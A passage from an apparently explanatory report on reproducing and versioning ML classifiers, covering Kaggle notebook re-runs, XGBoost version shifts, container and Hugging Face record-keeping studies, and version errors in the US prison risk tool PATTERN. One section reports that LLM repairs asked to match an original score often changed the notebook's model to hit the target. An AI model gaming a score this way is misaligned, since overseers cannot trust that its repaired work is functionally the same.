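| Timed out or failed in another way | 297 | 589 |

In the current environment, 3,171 notebooks (26%) reproduced their score. After the team rolled back the libraries to the versions from the submission date, only 1,487 (12%) did.

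### How far to trust the 26%

The study's weak part is its scoring. Kaggle does not release the hidden test answers for many competitions, so the team adapted the grader from *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI agents on Kaggle tasks. Where the original test set is not public, this grader sets aside 10% of the training data as a new test set. The notebook then trains on less data than it did originally and is scored on different test data, so its score could change even in a perfect copy of the original environment.

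The t-test handles such small shifts badly. A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference, and it is less likely to detect one when scores vary more. For example, if three invented notebooks each scored 0.850 on Kaggle and were each re-run ten times, the test would find a significant difference from 0.850 only for notebooks with t beyond about ±2.26.

| New scores | t | Verdict |
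|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.845, standard deviation 0.001 | −15.8 | Not reproducible |
| Mean 0.800, standard deviation 0.080 | −1.98 | Reproducible |
| 0.770 every time | undefined | Reproducible under the 10% rule |

The only notebook that fails is the one closest to its original score. The 26% could therefore be too low or too high, and the published counts are not enough to tell which.

The number of failures is more reliable because it depends on neither the new test set nor the t-test. More than half of the notebooks produced no usable predictions. A few of these wrote a file in the wrong format for the grader, but most raised errors. Two annotators classified the crashes in a sample of the failed notebooks and attributed about 55% to library problems and 39% to other environment problems. Among the 5,217 notebooks that produced predictions, 61% reproduced their score even under these rules.

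### Why the rollback made things worse

It seems odd that older libraries would make old code fail more often. The evidence from Jin and colleagues supports the conclusion that guessing an old environment from dates works badly. It does not establish their broader conclusion that it is a mistake to try to reconstruct the environment and better to update the code.

Kaggle no longer offers its container images from more than two years ago, so the team had to approximate them. A program listed the packages each notebook imports. For each package, the team looked up the newest version released before the notebook's submission date and told the installer to install nothing newer. They also chose the Python version by date, but used its latest patch release, so a notebook submitted on October 1, 2021 would get Python 3.9.25, which came out in October 2025.

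The rolled-back environment could still differ from the original. Kaggle's image may not have contained the newest version of a package on the day someone submitted a notebook. The list of imports leaves out indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages need. The team also installed everything inside the current container, so the system files below Python were still recent. They could not build a rolled-back environment for 365 notebooks, for reasons that included conflicting dependencies and package files that were no longer available.

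The rolled-back environments were poor approximations of the originals. The study included only notebooks that had run successfully in their original environments, so faithful copies should run nearly all of them. In the rolled-back environments, 60% produced no usable predictions. Among the rest, the share that matched the Kaggle score fell from 61% to 35%, although the libraries were supposed to be closer to the originals.

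The rollback therefore does not show that a properly saved environment fails. Testing that would require running old notebooks in their original images. Images for the most recent notebooks should still have been available, but the team applied the rollback to all 12,106.

### Is a repaired notebook the same model?

Jin and colleagues also built a system that updates the code instead. It runs a notebook, gives the errors, running time and score to a large language model, asks for a corrected notebook, and repeats this up to 16 times. If the notebook runs without errors but its score is too far from the original, the system asks the language model to bring the score closer.

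Of 8,210 notebooks that had failed in the current environment, 3,292 (40.1%) became reproducible with the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at an average cost of $0.65 per notebook. With GPT-OSS-120b, a smaller model that anyone can download, 3,683 (44.9%) became reproducible, at less than a cent per notebook. Stronger language models now exist and would probably recover more.

Two annotators then compared 368 pairs of original and updated notebooks for each model. They judged 71.5% of GPT-5.2's updates functionally equivalent to the original, but only 52.7% of GPT-OSS-120b's, even though GPT-OSS-120b restored more scores. If these rates held for the recovered notebooks, GPT-5.2 would have recovered equivalent code for about 29% of the 8,210 and GPT-OSS-120b for about 24%. These estimates are rough because, judging by the sample size, the annotators seem to have drawn from all the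 updated notebooks, including those that still failed.

Nearly half of the non-equivalent updates came from the step that adjusts the score, where the language model may change parameters or the notebook's model itself to reach the target. A matching score is therefore weak evidence that the notebook still does what it did before.

The XGBoost notebook ran again after a simple repair, in which GPT-5.2 renumbered its classes as 0 to 6. Its accuracy rose from 0.875 to 0.938, which passes the 10% rule even though the error rate halved. On a common test set, two classifiers with those accuracies would disagree on at least 6.3% of cases. The new test data, the newer library or both could account for the improvement.

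Functional equivalence is also a judgement about code. The annotators did not compare the two models' predictions case by case, and for most of these notebooks the original predictions would be hard to recover. A bank could use such a repair to get an old training program working again, but it would then have a new commit and a new model artefact, which it would need to test like any other new version.

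### A saved environment in Colombia

*Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (Vera-Jaramillo, 2026) provides the comparison that the Kaggle study lacks. It describes open-source software that estimates monthly employment figures for Colombia's 33 territories from 1993 onward. The official statistics office publishes monthly figures only at the national level. The software combines several statistical methods, including gradient-boosted trees.

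The project stores a reference copy of its results with their hashes and recomputes the results to check for changes. Vera-Jaramillo ran this check in three environments.

| Environment | Largest difference from the stored results |
|---|---|
| Locked to the recorded versions | None: the files were byte-identical |
| Newest numerical libraries, same minor release of the boosting library | 0.01 persons; 10⁻⁹ in rates |
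| Later minor release of the boosting library | 38,900 persons in a department's working-age population; 1,050 persons in the national labour force; 1.3 percentage points in a sector's share |

A minor release changes the middle number of a version, as from 3.0 to 3.1. Many developers upgrade to one without expecting existing programs to behave differently. Here the upgrade changed some regional figures by tens of thousands of people, while updates to the other numerical libraries had almost no effect. Randomness between runs cannot explain the difference, because repeated runs in the locked environment produced identical files.

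These outputs are estimates, not class labels, and similar shifts in a classifier's scores would change its decisions only for cases near the threshold. The table also gives maximum differences, so most figures moved less. The byte-identical result does not cover all of the training, because the project trained its neural network once and reuses the saved output, partly so that the monthly update does not depend on deep-learning software.

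Vera-Jaramillo does not trace the shift to a specific change in the boosting library, but XGBoost's release notes describe the kinds of change that could have such an effect. A boosted-tree model starts from a single initial prediction, which the trees then correct. According to XGBoost's *3.0.3 Patch Release (Jul 30 2025)*, version 3.0 estimates this starting value differently for a family of training objectives. XGBoost's *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* lists a new random number generator for sampling on GPUs, so a seed recorded in Git will generally select different training cases after the upgrade. The same release turns on support for categorical inputs by default. All of these changes can take effect without an edit to the user's code and without causing an error.

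Upgrading a library can also stop a saved model from loading. XGBoost 3.1 removed an old binary file format, according to the project's *3.1.3 Patch Release (Jan 08 2026)*. A bank that had saved its classifier only in that format would need an older version of XGBoost to load it.

The Colombian project now limits the boosting library to one minor series. It treats moving to a later series as a change of method, which requires a new version number and a note of which results changed. The same rule is sensible for a classifier, since upgrading the library can change the model as much as editing the training code can.

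### Lock files and containers

A lock file is a text file, small enough to commit to Git, that lists the exact version of every package in an environment, including indirect dependencies, usually with a hash of each package file. A plain requirements file, by contrast, may list only package names or ranges of acceptable versions. A lock file does not cover the operating system, drivers or hardware, and it works only while the listed packages are still available.

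A container image includes the package files and the system files below them. But it reproduces the original environment only as well as those files match the original ones, as work on scientific notebooks shows. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, started with 15,817 Python notebooks that listed their dependencies. They could install all the dependencies for 10,388, of which 1,203 ran without errors and 879 gave the original results.

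Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, tested whether containers would help. They took 443 notebooks from 116 repositories in the same collection and used a program to build a container image for each repository. Only 37 of the repositories had a requirements file, so the program also scanned each notebook for imported packages, which gave package names but not versions. It installed the packages on Python 3.10, although some notebooks dated from the time of Python 2.7.

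The containers solved the installation problem for 64 of the 96 repositories where it had occurred. However, only 59 of the 443 notebooks (13%) ran without errors, and 15 (3%) matched the original output in every cell. (The paper also reports a success rate above 70% for notebooks without a requirements file, which is incompatible with a total of 59.) The most common remaining errors were missing modules and missing data files. About a quarter of the notebooks contained code whose output varies between runs, such as random draws or the current time, and any such variation counts as a failure in an exact comparison of cells.

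As in the Kaggle rollback, the researchers were reconstructing environments that nobody had saved. Their results show that a container built years later from guessed packages rarely restores the original output, but they provide little evidence about whether an image saved when the notebook last worked would do so.

Developers often commit a Dockerfile, the recipe for building a Docker image, to Git in the belief that it preserves the environment. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tested this in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* with 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built. Of the 1,096 rebuilt images whose packages they could compare with the saved originals, only 70 had exactly the same package versions. A Dockerfile that installs a package without specifying a version gets whichever version is current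 on the day of the build.

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) gives a small example of how pinning versions helps. The original recipe starts from the base image "python:3.11-slim" and installs the Flask package without specifying a version, and two builds give different hashes. The corrected recipe identifies the base image by its hash, fixes Flask at version 3.0.0 and standardises the timestamps, and two builds then match. But it still does not fix the versions of the packages Flask needs, so a build made a year later might not match. The recipe should therefore install from a lock file.

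Identical hashes are a strict standard for container images. Solarin found that only 2.7% of 1,123 working recipes gave identical images when built twice in a row. The differences came largely from timestamps, logs and caches, which may have no effect on a classifier. A team can avoid the problem by keeping the finished image. *JunoBench* (2025), a collection of crashing machine-learning notebooks, archives the complete image, publishes its hash, and supplies the Dockerfile for anyone who wants to modify the image.

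However, someone has to store the image. Malka and colleagues identified where 3,620 images from 2023 were originally stored, and 2,079 of the images were no longer accessible. A bank that may have to re-run a classifier years later would need its own copy, kept for as long as applicants can dispute decisions.

Even a saved image does not preserve the whole software environment. A container uses the host machine's operating system kernel, and an image normally works on only one type of processor. Vera-Jaramillo warns that tree models may not give bit-identical results across operating systems and processor builds, so the Colombian project records the platform that produced its reference results. Old images also lack later security fixes. A bank could keep one on an isolated machine to re-run past decisions, but would be unwise to keep serving customers from it.

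## Repository studies and interviews: what developers record

Re-running or retraining an old classifier depends on records that people made at the time, usually without expecting an audit or dispute. Some researchers study these records by collecting the histories of public repositories and counting what they contain. Others interview practitioners or examine projects inside companies.

### Names and version numbers on Hugging Face

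Most repository studies look at Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Each model has its own Git repository, which holds the weights, configuration files and usually a description called a model card. The commit history therefore covers the model itself, which an ordinary code repository often leaves out.

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, collected the 196,211 language models on Hugging Face in March 2024 and kept 52,227 whose base model they could identify. A base model is a general-purpose model that other people adapt, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). Some of the adapted models are classifiers, such as "tweet-disaster-classifier".

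Hugging Face has no separate field for a version number, so owners tend to put version information in the model's name. Ajibode and colleagues read 384 names by hand and found 12 kinds of information in them, including the base model, size, task, language and date. These occurred in 148 combinations, with fewer than three names per combination on average. For example, "TinyLlama-1.1B-usk-v1" contains the base model, the number of parameters, an identifier and a version, while "myllm" contains only an identifier.

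A search for "v" followed by a number found version numbers in the names of 3,471 of the 52,227 models (6.6%). The true figure is somewhat higher, because the search missed names such as "ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1".

Owners can also mark a commit with a Git tag such as "v1.0", so that users can ask for that version. In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) found tagged releases for only about 550 of some 380,000 models, or roughly one in 700.

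### Weight changes under the same name

Ajibode and colleagues also looked for changes to a model's weights that came without a new version name. Their script listed the files changed in each repository's commits. For file types that usually hold weights, such as .bin and .safetensors, they counted each change in a file's hash as a possible new version of the model. People who load a model by name usually get the latest files, so they could receive different weights without noticing.

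According to the paper's table, 524,419 of the repositories' 1,282,874 file changes, or about 41%, affected weight files. The abstract instead presents 40.87% as the share of weight-file changes that appear in neither the version names nor the documentation, which the percentage does not measure.

To estimate the unannounced share, the paper compares the 524,419 weight changes with the 3,471 models that have a version number in their name. The ratio is 0.66%, which would leave more than 99% of the changes unannounced, probably an overestimate. The paper counts changed files, and developers often split a large model across many files, so replacing one model can add a dozen changes. Some training programs also upload the weights at regular intervals, which adds drafts that nobody means to release. The comparison covers only names, so a change that the owner explained in the model card still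 counts as unannounced.

The data do show that owners change weights far more often than they change names, so a model's name is a poor record of which weights someone used. The commit hash is a much better one, because a user who wrote it down can retrieve the same weights later, provided that the repository still exists. (Of the repositories in the study, 95 became inaccessible before it ended.)

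### What the commits explain

A commit history can show that the weights changed without explaining why. To study what owners change, Castaño and colleagues randomly sampled 50,000 models from November 2023, with over 200,000 commits, or about four per model. They gave each commit's title, message and list of changed files to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sorted the commits into categories designed for machine-learning projects.

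The most common categories were training infrastructure (changes to how the model trains), output data (such as adding a weight file in a new format) and project metadata (such as the settings file that Hugging Face creates with a new repository).

These labels are only a rough guide. Three of the paper's examples are commits that added model settings to the same kind of configuration file, but Gemini labelled one as a change to model structure, one as sharing and one as internal documentation. The team had compared its own labels with Gemini's on samples of 35 commits and revised the instructions until the two agreed closely. With 15 categories, each sample averages only two or three commits per category.

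The examples also show that many commit messages explain little. One owner added a new weight file with the message "Safetensor added. Use this." Another commit is titled "Upload folder using huggingface_hub", the upload software's default text. Someone investigating a changed prediction would learn from either message that files were added, but not what data or code produced them.

Model cards could supply this information, but a third of the models studied by Ajibode and colleagues had no card. Only 8,157 models, or 15.6%, had training data listed in the field that Hugging Face provides. The team then read 379 cards where that field was empty. About 12% named a dataset in the text, and 2% linked to one. If the sample is typical, the training data is named somewhere for roughly a fifth of all the models.

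A dataset's name is also a weak record of the training data, because several datasets can share a name and a dataset's contents can change. One card described its model as a version of BERT, a common base model, trained further on "an unknown dataset". One of the two researchers reading the cards at first mistook "Unknown" for the dataset's name.

### Semantic versioning

Many software developers follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which a version number has three parts, major.minor.patch, as in 2.4.1. They raise the major number when a change can break programs that rely on the software. Otherwise, they raise the minor number for new features and the patch number for fixes. If developers follow the convention, users can judge the risk of an upgrade from the version number alone.

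Ajibode and colleagues tested whether the numbers in model names work this way. They treated names with "v2" as major versions and names with "v1.2" as minor ones. They drew random samples of 330 major and 288 minor versions and looked for an earlier or later version by the same owner to compare with each. They found none for 57% of the major versions and 65% of the minor ones. The table shows what had changed in the pairs they could compare.

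| What changed between the two versions | Major | Minor | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13% | 0% | Yes |
| Size of the weight file | 67% | 48% | Yes |
| README file | 68% | 75% | No |
| Model card | 71% | 80% | No |

The team read the documentation for 71 major and 40 minor version pairs whose weight files had changed, and sorted the changes into nine categories. Major and minor versions did not differ significantly in six categories, including training data and model architecture, but they did in the other three, which were configuration, licence and miscellaneous changes.

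The abstract's conclusion that owners often choose major and minor version numbers arbitrarily is too strong. In the file comparison, the base model changed only in major versions, and replacing it is about as drastic as a change can be. With only 40 minor pairs, the tests on the nine categories could also easily miss a real difference.

A larger problem is that the team compared the sizes of the weight files for these pairs, instead of their hashes, to save computation. They assumed that files of the same size had no substantive changes. However, a network retrained with the same layers has the same number of weights, so its file is normally the same size whatever the new values are. In the loan example, replacing the parameters −2 and 4 with −3 and 5 would not change the file size. The comparison therefore misses ordinary retraining, which is probably the most common way a deployed classifier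 changes.

Documentation doesn't reliably make up for an uninformative version number. Between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of a model called Superswallow-70b, the weight file grew, but the only change in the README was the model's name.

Even a careful owner would find semantic versioning hard to apply to a model. Semantic versioning relies on a contract with the software's users, such as a list of functions and the inputs each accepts. Ajibode and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on what compatibility means for a language model. They suggest that fine-tuning on a new dataset should usually count as a minor change and a new base model as a major one. They also want Hugging Face to add separate fields for the version number and the model's origins, so that owners no longer have to put both in the name.

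Part of a classifier's contract is easy to write down. If the bank's loan classifier starts to require an extra input, or returns three risk grades instead of a yes or no, programs that call it may break, so a new major version number is appropriate.

Changes in individual decisions are harder to classify. Retraining does not change the form of the inputs or outputs, so under the usual rules it could count as a patch, which users install with little checking. Yet in the retraining experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the same data disagreed on up to a tenth of the images. Lowering the loan threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would not change the interface either, but the bank would flag more applicants.

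A team could tie the version number to measured churn, for example by requiring a new major version whenever more than 1% of decisions change on a fixed set of past cases. The limit would be a matter of judgement, and low overall churn could still hide a large change for one group.

### Training code on one site, weights on another

Developers of public language models often keep the training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face, so the record of one model is divided between two Git histories. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream*, examined whether activity on the two sites coincides. They selected 904 models with at least 10,000 downloads each and grouped those that share a GitHub repository into families, 325 in all. Models this popular probably have better records than most.

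The team divided each family's history into two-week periods and noted which periods had commits on each site. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, some of the activity coincided but much did not. Often, work on Hugging Face continued after work on GitHub had stopped. Only 2.5% of families had frequent activity that fully coincided. The average delay before work began on the second site was 15.82 days for families that started on GitHub and 22.35 days for those that started on Hugging Face.

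The paper's introduction presents the 15.82 days as the time it takes for changes on GitHub to be "reflected" on Hugging Face. But the researchers acknowledge that they compared only the timing of commits and did not trace particular changes from one site to the other. Unrelated edits to both sites in the same week could make a family look well coordinated.

Ajibode and colleagues read 80 GitHub commits from periods when the matching Hugging Face repositories had been inactive for at least three months. Most of these commits, such as tidying code or editing documentation, needed no counterpart on Hugging Face, so gaps in activity often do no harm. This casts doubt on the researchers' claim that their measurements are a lower bound on the true lack of coordination.

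The researchers also found fixes that they thought should have reached Hugging Face but did not, though not all of their examples are convincing. In one GitHub commit, the FastChat project fixed how its software splits text for ChatGLM2, but a different organisation publishes ChatGLM2, so FastChat's developers may have had nothing of their own to update on Hugging Face.

The GitHub repository for AraBERT, an Arabic language model, dates from February 21, 2020, and its Hugging Face page from six days later. On March 12, the developers corrected the training code, which had used a fixed number of training steps instead of the variable meant to control it. The next relevant change on Hugging Face was a new weight file on July 7. That file might contain a model retrained with the corrected code, or it might contain the old weights in another format. Ajibode and colleagues found nothing connecting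 the file to the March correction.

Even if each of AraBERT's histories is complete and accurate, they don't show whether the new weights came after the correction. Anyone could have checked this if the July commit had included the hash of the GitHub commit used for training. Adding the hash would have taken a few seconds in July, but it might be impossible to work out today.

### Applications that call someone else's model

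Many applications send each request to a model that another company hosts. The developer chooses the model by writing its name in the code. Some names refer to one fixed version and often include a date. Others, such as "gpt-4o", refer to a model family, and the provider can redirect them to a newer version, which may give different answers.

For *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that scans Python code for risky ways of calling language models. They ran it on 692 open-source applications, most of which had been active within the past year. In 381 of the applications (55%), it found at least one call that did not pin the model version.

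The researchers tested the program on hand-labelled files. Of the 97 calls it flagged as unpinned, 84 were, and it missed 14 others. It reads one file at a time, so it can wrongly flag a call when another file sets the version. The 55% also counts an application with a single unpinned call in a test script the same as one that never pins anything. It is safer to conclude that unpinned calls are common than that most applications depend on them.

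The program also found that 44% of the applications had at least one call that did not set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Those calls use the provider's default, which the provider can change. The program was less accurate at detecting these calls, missing about a third of them.

Many of these developers had not pinned a model name, although doing so would have taken almost no effort and closed part of the gap in their records. A pinned name is a short piece of text in the source code, and Git would record it like any other line, so Git's limitations explain little of the gap.

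### Inside companies

Some developers use DVC to connect their code to their data and models. DVC keeps large files outside Git and commits small text files containing their hashes. Barrak, Eghan and Adams (2021), in *On the Co-evolution of ML Pipelines and Source Code*, studied 391 GitHub projects that used DVC, 25 of them in detail. About a quarter of the proposed changes to source code also required a change to DVC's files, as did about half of the proposed changes to tests. Data, models and code in these projects often changed together, so a history of the code alone would have missed related changes. Because the study included only projects that used DVC, it does not show how common such record-keeping is.

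Data versioning may be uncommon in companies. In *Project Smells*, Van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2022) examined eight machine-learning projects at the bank ING. All eight used Git, but none used DVC, a tool for versioning data. The projects may still have recorded their data in another way, such as with dated copies in a database or a different tool.

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in production, in areas such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The engineers valued old versions partly because they could switch back to one when a new model caused problems. Switching back only requires re-running the old artefact, so a company can reliably restore last month's model but still be unable to retrain it or explain how it differs from this month's.

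Other teams keep fewer records because of the limited resources, patient-data rules and pressure to ship described earlier. Patient-data rules prevented one team from storing model versions, and a better tool would help that team only if it could run on hardware the rules allowed.

### How far this applies to ordinary classifiers

The percentages from Hugging Face are a poor estimate of practice at a bank or hospital. Almost anyone can publish a model there, and many of the models are experiments. One model in the study by Ajibode and colleagues was named "my_awesome_qa_model", which comes from a Hugging Face tutorial. A student who completes a tutorial has little reason to document the result. A bank has more reason to keep records because it may have to defend its classifier's decisions. The studies also mainly cover language models, whose size and dependence on other people's base models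 create problems that a small classifier for tabular data does not have.

The company studies are closer to the right setting, but eight projects at one bank and 18 interviews cannot show how common a practice is. Engineers may also describe how their team is supposed to work and leave out the exceptions. Repository studies avoid this problem because they examine what people committed, but they cannot show why a record is missing or whether the owner keeps a better one in private.

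Despite these differences, both kinds of study found that developers keep code in Git much more reliably than they record which data and weights belong to it. The record-keeping failures seen on Hugging Face could also happen in a company. If a server loads whichever file is currently named "credit-model-latest", its decisions can change while the name stays the same. If engineers keep training code in one system and model artefacts in another, they can lose track of which code produced which artefact, as happened with AraBERT.

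Some of this is easier to fix when the classifier is small. The bank in the loan example could commit the parameters, mean and threshold along with the code. The training data would still be hard to version, because they contain private information and change with each refresh. The bank would need a protected copy of each training set, or a database that could reproduce the data as they stood on a given date.

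An organisation can learn more about the quality of its own records from a small internal test than from any of these studies. It could pick 20 past decisions at random and ask its engineers to find the exact model artefact behind each one, along with the code, data and settings that produced that artefact.

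## Case reports: a prison risk tool and a hospital sepsis alert

Case reports can show whether missing records led to wrong decisions about people, which repository studies that count those records rarely do. One of the most detailed case reports concerns PATTERN, which the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to classify prisoners by their risk of reoffending. In 2020, two outside researchers examined the files behind PATTERN and found that prison staff were using a slightly different tool from the one its developers had tested, although both were called "version 1.2".

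### What PATTERN decides

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to create a risk assessment for federal prisoners and to review it in public every year. The result was the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN. It predicts general and violent recidivism in the three years after release. General recidivism means a return to federal prison or any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences. Violent recidivism means an arrest for a suspected act of violence.

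Men and women have separate scoring tables for the general and violent outcomes, four in all. Cut-offs turn each table's score into a category of minimum, low, medium or high risk. A prisoner's overall category is the higher of the two.

The boundary between low and medium risk matters most. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) explains that eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days of taking part in approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn five more. Prisoners can use these credits to move earlier to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before using their credits.

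### How coefficients became points

The developers had records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between fiscal years 2009 and 2015. They trained the model on the earlier releases and tested it on those from the last two years. They used boosted regression, which fits a model over many rounds, keeps the items that help predict the outcome, and drops the rest. It gives each remaining item a coefficient, a number that measures how strongly the item affects the prediction.

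Staff were going to score prisoners on paper, so the developers turned the coefficients into whole numbers. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) illustrates this with age. The developers sorted ages into six bands, numbered from 0 for the oldest to 5 for the youngest. In the general table for men, age had a coefficient of 0.07, which became a multiplier of 7, so the bands were worth 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 points. In general,

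score = m₁k₁ + m₂k₂ + … + mₙkₙ,

where kⱼ is the number of the prisoner's band on item j and mⱼ is the item's coefficient multiplied by 100 and rounded. Items that reduce risk, such as completing courses, subtract points.

Nobody could rebuild the points from the coefficients alone, partly because of the rounding. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes a rule, used for the later version 1.3, that raised very small coefficients to 0.01 to keep their items in the tool. In the violent-recidivism table for men, the count of all incident reports had a coefficient of 0.001, so it received ten times its estimated weight.

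The numbering of the bands matters too. The developers had numbered the criminal history bands 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in version 1.2. In version 1.3, the reviewers renumbered them 0 to 5, and the coefficients doubled. In the men's general table, a man in the second band got 8 points in both versions (2 × 4 in version 1.2 and 1 × 8 in version 1.3). Someone who compared only the coefficients could wrongly conclude that his score had changed.

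### Four things called version 1.2

The Department of Justice released PATTERN in July 2019 and revised it after public comment. It published the revised version's point tables in *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) and the cut-offs in a separate report later that year. The Bureau of Prisons wrote a manual and a scoring sheet, and staff began filling in the sheets by hand in January 2020.

That August, the National Institute of Justice, the Department's research agency, hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to do the annual review. They found that "version 1.2" could refer to any of four things.

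| What people called version 1.2 | How it differed from the others |
|---|---|
| The developers' analysis code and data | Correct points and cut-offs, but some variables did not match their published definitions |
| The published tables | Three wrong rows of points and one wrong cut-off |
| The Bureau's manual and scoring sheet | The same four mistakes, and a different rule for counting old infractions |
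| The risk levels that staff recorded | More than 20% differed from the Bureau's own computer calculation |

A Git history of the analysis code would have covered only the first row.

### The errors in the tables

The National Institute of Justice listed the following errors in its January 2021 review.

| Item | Table | Published | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last serious infraction | Violent, men | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
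| Time since last serious infraction | General, women | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Criminal history | Violent, women | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Cut-off between minimum and low | General, men | 11 | 9 |

These look like copying mistakes. The values in the first two rows are swapped, and the wrong criminal history points for women are the correct ones for men. The review doesn't explain how the mistakes happened, but printing the tables directly from the analysis code would have prevented this kind of error.

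The criminal history error could be serious. A woman in the top band for criminal history who scores zero on every other item gets 20 points for violent recidivism under the published table, which is medium risk, but only 10 under the correct table, which is low risk. The cut-off error mattered less for time credits, because it affected only men who scored 9 or 10, and men at both minimum and low risk qualify for the extra days.

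### Variables with two definitions

The other errors were in the analysis code. The published tool defined age as the prisoner's age at assessment, and staff scored it that way, but the developers had used age at release. They had also measured 11 other items, including infractions, courses completed and history of violence, at the release date instead of the latest assessment.

The two dates can be years apart for someone early in a long sentence. Even a short gap can matter, because prisons tend to provide drug treatment just before release. In the developers' data, 21% of people had completed drug treatment. When the reviewers rebuilt the data using the date of the last assessment, only 7% had. The new data also came from updated sources, so the date may not explain the whole difference.

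Several other items also differed from their descriptions:

- The count of completed courses included courses that people had joined but not finished.
- Each day of work in the federal prison industries counted as a separate completed work programme. A prisoner who worked there for two days was already in the top band.
- People who had completed both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind, which is worth less.
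- The code counted every infraction during the current sentence, however old, while the scoring sheet covered only the last 120 months. Staff also counted infractions in pretrial detention, which the code left out.

The developers had also meant to exclude people who died within three years of release, but left them in the sample by mistake. People who have died can't be arrested, so they would tend to be counted as successes.

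The weights came from one set of variables and staff applied them to another, so even a scoring sheet that follows the published definitions exactly does not solve the problem.

This also affects the accuracy figures that the Department published for version 1.2. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was between 0.77 and 0.79 for the four tables. Those figures came from the analysis code, which used the correct points and variables measured at release, so they don't measure the accuracy of the sheet that staff filled in.

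### Two accounts of what went wrong in practice

The National Institute of Justice's two reviews from 2021 appear to contradict each other about whether prisoners received wrong scores. In January, the Institute wrote that the developers' analysis had used the correct weights, but that PATTERN "as implemented by BOP" (the Bureau of Prisons) contained slight coding errors. In December, it wrote that the coding discrepancies were limited to the developers' analysis, and that the Bureau had been scoring the items correctly "all along".

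The accounts are consistent if "coding" refers to different errors in each. The January sentence is about the wrong points and cut-off, which did reach the Bureau's scoring sheet. The December review confirms this by listing the same four corrections to the manual and sheets. Its reassurance is about the definitions of variables such as age and completed courses, which staff had applied as published.

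Even so, "all along" is slightly overstated, because the infraction counts as defined in version 1.3 leave out pretrial detention, which the Bureau had been including.

### How many people the errors affected

The reviews contain four figures for the size of the problem. They measure different things, so they cannot be added together.

| Comparison | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.2 as used, against the same version with corrected points and cut-off | 1,745 people changed category | Errors in the tables |
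| Weights in version 1.2, against weights re-estimated from corrected variables | 37 of 60 changed | Wrongly measured variables |
| Version 1.2 as used, against provisional version 1.3 | 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women changed category | New weights and cut-offs, and errors in the tables |
| Levels recorded by staff, against the Bureau's computer calculation | More than 20% differed | Mainly scoring by hand |

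The Institute once confused the first and third comparisons. In the January review as first released, it said that the Bureau would reassess 14,170 people. According to a footnote in the corrected release, this was the number of people whose category changed under provisional version 1.3, which the Attorney General had not approved. The Bureau would fix only the errors in the tables, which meant reassessing 1,745 people.

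Provisional version 1.3 was a trial. The reviewers corrected the variables, reran the developers' method on the original training sample, and chose new cut-offs to keep the size of each category and its reoffending rate about the same. They then scored 130,669 people who were in prison on November 28, 2020. The Bureau's researchers separately repeated the calculation and got the same results.

Among the men, 6,680 moved to a higher category and 6,730 to a lower one. These changes nearly cancelled out, so a manager who looked only at how many men were in the higher and lower categories would have seen little difference. In all, 5,130 men and 348 women crossed the boundary between low and medium.

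The comparison does not isolate the effect of the wrongly measured variables, because it started from version 1.2 as the Bureau was using it, with the errors in the tables. The violent table for women suggests that these errors made a difference. On that table, 27% of women changed category, and 1,824 of those 2,080 women moved down. Removing a mistake that doubled the points for criminal history would be expected to move women down, although the new weights and cut-offs also had an effect. Far fewer women changed overall category, because the general table determines it for most of them.

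Scoring by hand produced the most mismatches. The Bureau's researchers had written a program, called a simulator, that calculated risk levels from administrative records. For more than one prisoner in five, its result differed from the level staff had recorded. Staff had saved only the final level in digital form, not the total score or the points for each item, so the researchers couldn't tell from the database where the two calculations had diverged. They had to ask regional offices for a sample of the paper forms, which showed that mismatches were most common on complicated items, such as infractions and courses, but also occurred on simple ones.

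A mismatch does not show which of the two levels was wrong. But if the 20% applies to everyone in the November 2020 sample, more than 26,000 people had mismatched levels, about 15 times as many as the Bureau reassessed because of the errors in the tables. A perfect record of the model would not have revealed any of these mismatches, because they occurred when people applied the model.

In January 2021, the Institute said that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn time credits, because the pandemic had stopped prisoners from attending programmes. That reasoning weakened when the Department changed how it awards credits. According to GAO, eligible prisoners now earn credits based on their status, even when no programme is available.

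### Versions 1.2-R and 1.3

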